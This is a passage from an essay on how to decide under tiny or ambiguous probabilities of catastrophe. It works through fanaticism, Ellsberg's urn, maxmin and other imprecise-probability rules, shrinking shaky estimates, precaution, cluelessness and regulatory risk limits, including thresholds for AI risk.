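Defenders of a ceiling on utility can answer that unbounded utility violates continuity, a standard axiom of rational choice. Continuity implies that if one option is better than a modest good, a small enough chance of that option must be worse than the modest good. But if utility is unbounded, a St Petersburg game can have infinite expected utility, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing it is better than the modest good. Kosonen concludes that the usual axioms for maximising expected utility require utility to be bounded. Anyone who uses those axioms to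 defend the donor's calculation therefore has to explain why there is no ceiling, or accept one high enough to leave the calculation intact.

### Background uncertainty

Wilkinson summarises a different argument for taking some long shots, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It relies only on a weak principle, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every possible level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a higher chance. Almost everyone agrees that the dominant option is better.

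On its own, a 1 in a billion chance of saving a vast number of lives doesn't dominate saving one life for certain, because the certain option is much more likely to save at least one. But the total value of the world also depends on things that neither option affects, such as how many other planets have life. Suppose a donor thinks this background value is equally likely to be anywhere in a range equivalent to 100 billion lives. For any total in that range, saving one life raises the chance of reaching it by 1 in 100 billion. The long shot raises that chance by 1 in a billion multiplied by the chance that the world would otherwise fall short. So the long shot does more for every total that the world would otherwise have more than a 1 in 100 chance of missing.

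The long shot adds less than the certain gain does to the chance of reaching totals that the world is almost certain to reach anyway, so it doesn't quite dominate. It can dominate if extremely low and extremely high background values are likelier than under an even spread or a bell curve. Wilkinson's example is the Cauchy distribution, a curve with a peak in the middle and very long tails. The curve is wide enough for this if its scale, which measures its spread, is at least the certain gain divided by the probability of the long shot. For one certain life and a 1 in a billion chance, a scale of a billion lives is enough.

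Tarsney argues that we are uncertain enough about life elsewhere in the universe for stochastic dominance to favour many gambles with odds of 1 in a billion, and probably some with much longer odds. Even someone who only suspects that the background has such long tails should include them in her overall estimate. For the $4,000 donor, who could otherwise save one child, the required scale is 100 billion lives, about 12 times the Earth's present population.

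However, the argument might extend beyond long shots that seem reasonable. Bostrom's Pascal gives up only one day for his 1 in 10 quadrillion chance, so the required scale is 10 quadrillion days. At Balfour's 20,000 days per life, that is 500 billion lives, only five times the donor's figure. Uncertainty about the universe that is wide enough to justify the donation may therefore be nearly wide enough to justify paying the mugger.

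Wilkinson also describes an awkward consequence for anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts stochastic dominance. Suppose a donor's only background uncertainty is about how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, and years of research could settle it. While she is uncertain, she should choose the long shot. But she knows that she would prefer the certain good whatever the research showed. It seems irrational to choose the long shot when she knows that learning more would change her mind.

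Wilkinson takes this as a reason to accept fanaticism, and Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, now agrees that the intuition against long shots is untenable in its most general form. A more cautious person could reply that nobody will ever learn how much happiness there is in other galaxies, so she will never actually change her mind. She could then follow expected value where background uncertainty supports it and ignore longer shots. But two donors with the same evidence about extinction could still reach opposite decisions because one was more certain about life on other planets.

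## Choosing when the probability itself is in doubt

Bostrom's Pascal had a definite credence, 1 in 10 quadrillion, that the mugger would keep his promise. But an official who asks how likely extinction is by 2050 may hear figures from 0.03 to 3 percent and have no good reason to choose any one of them. Economists call uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity", to distinguish it from uncertainty about what will happen, and they disagree about whether it should affect a decision.

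### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, thought it reasonably could. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
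| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But most also prefer D to C. Both of these bets win on yellow, so the second preference suggests that they think black is more likely than red. No single probability for black fits both choices. Ellsberg tried the bets on leading economists and statisticians. Some chose consistently, but Leonard Savage made the usual choices and didn't want to change them, even though they violate his own axioms.

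The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a player can remove the ambiguity by flipping a coin and betting on black if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. Her chance of winning is then exactly one in three, whatever the mix of black and yellow balls, so she has no reason to pay extra for the bet on red. This is a good reply about urns, but officials can't use a coin to swap an unknown risk of extinction for a known one.

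### Four rules for one measure

Suppose a disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure costs 0.02 percent of the loss, so it pays for itself if the probability is above 0.2 percent, but credible estimates run from 0.03 to 3 percent.

| Risk without the measure | Expected loss if the government does nothing | Expected loss plus cost if it acts | Gain from acting |
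|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | $30 billion | $47 billion | −$17 billion |
| 0.3% | $300 billion | $290 billion | $10 billion |
| 3% | $3,000 billion | $2,720 billion | $280 billion |

A government that settles on 0.3 percent and maximises expected value should act, since its expected gain is $10 billion. The width of the range makes no difference as long as the average estimate is 0.3 percent.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out a more cautious rule. If C is the set of probabilities that someone takes seriously, the value of an option f is its expected utility under whichever of them makes it look worst:

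V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

She chooses the option with the highest V. Here both options are worst at 3 percent, where acting costs $2,720 billion and doing nothing costs $3,000 billion, so the government should act. It would pay up to $300 billion for the measure, ten times its limit at 0.3 percent.

This rule fits Ellsberg's choices, because the worst case for black is that there are no black balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from axioms about preferences. One of these, which they call uncertainty aversion, implies that if two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either. Raiffa's coin is an example, since it turns two ambiguous bets into a known one-in-three chance of winning.

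The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that maxmin looks too pessimistic, and describes a compromise that takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best expected values. The compromise changes little in this case, because a government that gave the worst case a weight of just 6 percent would still act.

A third approach requires unanimity, so one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the range. Acting is better at 3 percent but worse at 0.03 percent, so neither option is better than the other. The economist Truman Bewley's version of the rule favours whatever people are already doing, so the government would do nothing. Under maximality, the government may do either. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as a natural extension of expected value.

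Maximality can also permit odd compromises. Suppose a half-sized programme costs $11 billion and cuts the risk by a twentieth. At every probability, either the full measure or doing nothing beats it. Maximality still allows it because neither alternative beats it across the whole range. The full measure doesn't beat it at 0.03 percent, and doing nothing doesn't beat it at 3 percent. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows only options that are best at some probability in the range, so it excludes the half-sized programme. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares these and other rules, and shows that maximality allows every option that E-admissibility allows.

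Minimax regret compares the result of each choice with the best result available. If the government acts and the risk is 0.03 percent, it has wasted $17 billion. If it does nothing and the risk is 3 percent, it has missed a gain of $280 billion. Acting has the smaller maximum regret, so under this rule the government should act. With two options like these, the rule gives the same answer as expected value at the midpoint of the range, here about 1.5 percent.

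However, a third option can change the ranking of the first two. Suppose the government could also speed up a risky technology, which would gain $300 billion if the risk is 0.03 percent and lose $300 billion if it is 3 percent. This option's maximum regret is $580 billion, so the rule excludes it. But the possible gain raises the maximum regret of the safety measure to $317 billion and that of doing nothing to $300 billion. Under the rule, the government should now do nothing, although neither of its original options has changed.

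### A measure with a risk of its own

So far we have assumed that the measure itself is harmless. Suppose instead that the measure is research on dangerous viruses, which might cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. The government's best guess is that the research adds 0.005 percentage points to the risk, but it can't rule out any figure from 0 to 0.5 points.

On the best guesses, the research prevents $30 billion of expected damage, causes $5 billion and costs $20 billion, so the government still gains $5 billion. Under maxmin, the government now has to assume the worst about the research as well. Its expected loss is then $2,700 billion from the original danger, $500 billion from the research and $20 billion in costs. The total, $3,220 billion, is $220 billion more than the expected loss from doing nothing.

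| Rule | Harmless measure | Measure that might cause the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the best guesses | Act | Act |
| Maxmin | Act | Do nothing |
| Unanimity | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimax regret | Act | Do nothing |

The maxmin answer reverses again if the government raises the top of its range for the original danger from 3 percent to anything above 5.2 percent. The decision then depends on the most extreme figures that anyone considers worth including, which usually have the least evidence behind them. Expected value also depends on extreme figures, but only in proportion to how plausible they are.

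### Shrinking a shaky estimate

Another response to a shaky estimate is to move it towards what we would have believed without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He points out that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating site he describes gets the same result by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all set at the site's average rating, which was 3.66 at the time. By that formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

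For charities there are no reviews to count, so Karnofsky weights the starting belief, or prior, and the new estimate by how precise each is. If the prior has mean m₀ and variance v₀, and the estimate has mean m₁ and variance v₁, the adjusted mean is

m = (m₀/v₀ + m₁/v₁) / (1/v₀ + 1/v₁).

Dario Amodei, long before he ran Anthropic, wrote up this analysis at GiveWell's request.

Suppose an official's prior for extinction by 2050 has a median of 0.01 percent, and a new estimate is 0.3 percent. She thinks either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so she gives each a standard deviation of one order of magnitude on a logarithmic scale. Because the two are equally precise, her new median is halfway between them on that scale, at about 0.055 percent. This is well below the 0.2 percent at which the $20 billion measure pays for itself.

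But expected value uses the mean, which is about 0.21 percent. Her remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71 orders of magnitude, and the high possibilities raise the mean far more than the low ones reduce it. She thinks there is only a 4 percent chance that the right figure is above 1 percent, but figures that high account for more than two-fifths of the mean. The harmless measure therefore passes, with a gain of about $0.6 billion.

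Such a narrow result depends heavily on how precise the official thinks her prior and the estimate are.

| Spread of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Spread of the estimate | New median | New mean | Does the measure pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.15% | 0.26% | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.055% | 0.21% | Just |
| 1 | 2 | 0.020% | 0.16% | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.020% | 0.034% | No |

The last two rows have the same median, but one mean is five times the other. Being confident that the risk is low reduces the mean much more than distrusting the new estimate does.

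It is also easy to apply the adjustment twice by mistake. Karnofsky was criticizing calculations that leave out the prior, such as a product of several guesses. A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.3 percent has presumably already considered how rarely species like ours die out. Shrinking her estimate towards a prior based on the same fact would count that fact twice.

Karnofsky also uses the formula against Pascal's mugging. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of size X could easily be wrong by X, the adjusted value is X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so larger claims are worth less. This result depends on the error growing with the claim and on a prior that makes huge values extremely unlikely. In the extinction example, which uses a logarithmic scale with a fixed spread, a claim 100 times larger would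 raise the adjusted mean tenfold.

### The optimizer's curse

Shrinking estimates matters most when someone picks the best of several options. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will disappoint on average even if every estimate is unbiased, because the option with the highest estimate is often the one that was overestimated the most. In one of the paper's examples, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. If the standard deviation is instead one order of magnitude, the highest estimate for three equally good programmes will typically be seven times the true value.

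The effect is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some faulty simulation results in the paper, but this pattern remained. Coverage Critic (2019) points out that donors who compare charities informally are also looking for the best of several uncertain options, so the curse can affect them even if they never write down a number. Similarly, a researcher who looks through dozens of possible catastrophes for the most alarming one will probably find one whose estimate is too high.

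Smith and Winkler's remedy is again to shrink each estimate towards a prior. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that their paper and a similar one a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole set of options. An evaluator with results from 50 malaria programmes can see how much such programmes usually differ. Nobody has a comparable set of measured extinction risks, so the official's prior median of 0.01 percent is itself a judgment.

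### Precaution

Precautionary principles are meant to guide decisions when there is no credible probability. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But a government still needs some idea of the risk to know whether a measure is cost-effective. Stronger precautionary principles put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a possibly dangerous activity.

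Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. Virus research might start a pandemic, but banning it might prevent the discovery of a vaccine that would stop one, so the principle rules out both the research and the ban. In his view, people believe the principle gives an answer because they notice only some of the risks.

The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a sensible principle must also apply to the precautions it recommends. If a bare possibility of disaster is enough to stop the research, a bare possibility that the ban leads to disaster must be enough to stop the ban. The regulator should therefore require stronger evidence until the principle no longer rules out the precaution it recommends. This answers the charge that the principle is incoherent, but the regulator must again judge how likely each disaster is.

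Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can make sense to eliminate the worst outcome, provided that doing so doesn't cost too much or create comparable dangers. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a similar rule under three conditions from John Rawls. The probabilities must be unreliable, the worst outcomes must be unacceptable, and people must care little about gains beyond what caution guarantees. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, because otherwise someone could block any proposal by inventing a disaster.

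These conditions partly answer the economist John Harsanyi, who objected that a person who always guards against the worst case could never cross a road. We have a good idea of how dangerous roads are, so the rule doesn't apply to crossing them. A $20 billion measure against a $100 trillion loss seems to meet the condition about gains, if it has no dangerous side effects. Stopping a technology that might cure common diseases probably doesn't meet it, since people care a great deal about those cures.

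### Cluelessness

Sunstein and his critics discuss side effects that people can name, while the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers ones that nobody can estimate. For example, helping someone across a road delays a few drivers, which may change which children are conceived and even whether a future dictator is born. Greaves thinks we can ignore this possibility, because we have no more reason to expect a dictator if we help than if we don't.

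Greaves considers other cases much harder. Preventing malaria saves children, but it may also change population growth, politics and the environment for centuries. We have some reasons to expect these effects to be good and others to expect them to be bad, and we don't know how to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness. The reasons on each side are different in kind, so they don't cancel out as they do in the road example.

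Suppose a programme will save 1,000 lives, and its side effects might raise or lower the chance of extinction by up to 1 in 10 billion. If extinction would prevent 10^14 future lives, those side effects are worth, in expectation, anything from 10,000 lives lost to 10,000 saved. The total is between 9,000 lost and 11,000 saved, so under the unanimity rule it isn't clear that the programme is better than doing nothing. Andreas Mogensen applies maximality in this way to two charities. He argues that someone who cares about the far future may be unable to say that preventing malaria is better than granting the wishes of seriously ill children.

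Some people take this as a reason to work directly on preventing extinction, because the intended effect is then as large as the unintended ones. This helps only if we are fairly confident whether the total effect is good or bad. Safety research might lower the risk from AI, but it might also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. If the total effect could plausibly be harmful, the unanimity rule again does not settle the choice.

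Someone who averages her credences can still reach a decision. If she considers harmful and helpful side effects equally likely and equally large, the programme saves 1,000 lives in expectation. Mogensen's argument therefore depends on the claim that our evidence is too poor to justify any average. That seems plausible for effects centuries away, but anyone who accepts it has to explain why it doesn't make almost every choice permissible.

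### Waiting to learn

Better evidence can sometimes replace a decision rule. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that the probability of extinction is 3 percent, and a 10 in 11 chance that it is 0.03 percent. Her average is 0.3 percent, so she expects a net gain of $10 billion from the measure after its $20 billion cost. If she could first find out which figure is right, she would act only if it were 3 percent, and her expected net gain would be 1/11 of $280 billion, or about $25 billion. The information is therefore worth about $15 billion to her.

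A year's delay would leave people unprotected for one of the 24 years. If the risk is spread evenly over those years and the research is certain to give the answer, the expected gain after waiting is still about $24 billion. She should wait even if a year of research has only an 8 percent chance of settling the question. A measure can pass a cost-benefit test today and still be worth postponing. But if nothing is likely to settle the question, postponing the measure leaves people exposed for longer with no likely benefit.

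Waiting is especially valuable when a mistake would be permanent. Suppose releasing a new technology would bring $1 trillion in benefits, with a 0.5 percent chance of the $100 trillion disaster. Releasing it now is worth $500 billion in expectation. If a year's delay costs $50 billion but reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous, waiting is worth about $945 billion. Waiting is still better with imperfect tests, as long as they would catch more than about a tenth of the cases in which the technology is dangerous. Economists call the extra benefit of waiting to learn quasi-option value. It disappears if a developer can withdraw the technology before it does any harm, since the developer can then learn by releasing it.

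Someone who follows maxmin may not want free information. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, so its expected value is $50. Someone has also drawn a ball from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A friend who has seen both results offers to tell her either "heads and red, or tails and black" or "heads and black, or tails and red". If she hears the first, the probability of heads becomes the probability of red, which could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If she hears the second, it becomes the probability of black, which has the same range. Either way, the ticket's worst-case expected value falls from $50 to zero, so she would pay him to keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses this widening of the range as dilation. It is a serious objection to using maxmin where people expect to learn more.

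### Official limits

Safety regulators usually set a limit on risk instead of choosing a decision rule. In the United Kingdom, the Health and Safety Executive regards a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of death as the most a worker should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the most an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public. It treats a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Companies have to reduce risks between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

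In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a safety goal that people living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than a thousandth of their risk of dying in all other accidents. This limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. The table compares these standards with the sample values, expressed as the risk to one person.

| Standard or estimate | Yearly chance of death | Chance over 24 years |
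|---|---|---|
| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.24% |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1 million | 0.0024% |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | About 1 in 2 million | 0.0012% |
| Sample value for extinction | 1 in 8,000 | 0.3% |
| Sample value for mass death with survivors, if it kills 10% | 1 in 4,600 | 0.51% |

Either sample value would exceed the UK limit for the public. The comparison is rough, because the limits apply to a particular activity and the sample values cover every cause. A regulator could enforce such a limit on one laboratory or company, but not on the world's total risk of nuclear war.

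The Health and Safety Executive also has a stricter standard for accidents with many victims. It considers a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year intolerable for an accident that kills at least 50 people. If the limit fell in proportion as the death toll rose, an event that killed 820 million people would have to be rarer than 1 in 82 billion a year. No company could show that an event was this rare, because the chance of a flaw in its safety argument would be far larger.

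Nuclear regulators can at least compare one of their targets with experience. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a subsidiary target of no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone, which is about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Most of those reactors were outside the United States, and three of the five meltdowns had the same cause, but the record is still a reason for regulators to check their models.

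Planetary defence uses thresholds that trigger action in stages. An international network of observatories issues a warning when an asteroid more than about 10 metres across has at least a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. Space agencies start planning possible missions when the asteroid is more than about 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years. Asteroid 2024 YR4 met the criteria for both stages in early 2025. Staged thresholds work well here because telescope time is cheap and impacts are usually years away. Agencies also know that deflection is possible, since NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022.

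The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US government to assess together the global catastrophes that could occur in the next 30 years. The Act's definitions, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), equate existential risk with human extinction and describe a global catastrophe as something that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization". The second definition specifies no death toll, so it could cover far more than mass death.

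In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organisation RAND for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They give probabilities for some of these risks but decline to make them the main result. A supereruption has about a 1 in 15,000 chance each year, while published estimates for nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. They call the likelihood for AI "deeply uncertain" and give no figure. They think the evidence for several risks is too poor, and the kinds of evidence are too different, to compare the risks fairly on a single scale of probability.

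Willis and colleagues describe how each disaster could unfold and where people could intervene. They also chart the risks by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is. They advise writing detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and paying for research where more could be learned. If the uncertainty can't be resolved, they say governments should adapt their plans as events develop. They also warn against treating low confidence in an estimate as a low probability.

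This is useful to an agency looking for weak points, such as a shortage of stored food that would matter in several disasters, but it doesn't show whether a $20 billion measure is worth the money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* treats the Act as a blueprint for such assessments, but says that no government yet has a systematic effort to understand these risks.

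### Thresholds for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the level at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. Most companies have done this by describing dangerous abilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, because they can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. That year, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and then use that figure to help choose which abilities should trigger safeguards. They thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly.

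The law hasn't gone much further. Neither California's law on frontier AI nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a maximum probability of disaster. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies that sign the EU code agree to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

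IDM reports that many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would normally require action. Eighteen of the 24 risks in the MIT survey reached that level, but AI companies aren't obliged to act unless a regulator adopts the limit. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to disregard forecasts of extinction from AI, write in AI as Normal Technology that a 10 percent chance over a few decades would obviously make the risk a top priority.

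A regulator that adopted a numerical limit would still have to decide whose estimate of the risk to use. The UK limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, allows a risk of about 0.78 percent over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters, about half the allowed risk, and 3 percent among experts, almost four times the allowed risk.
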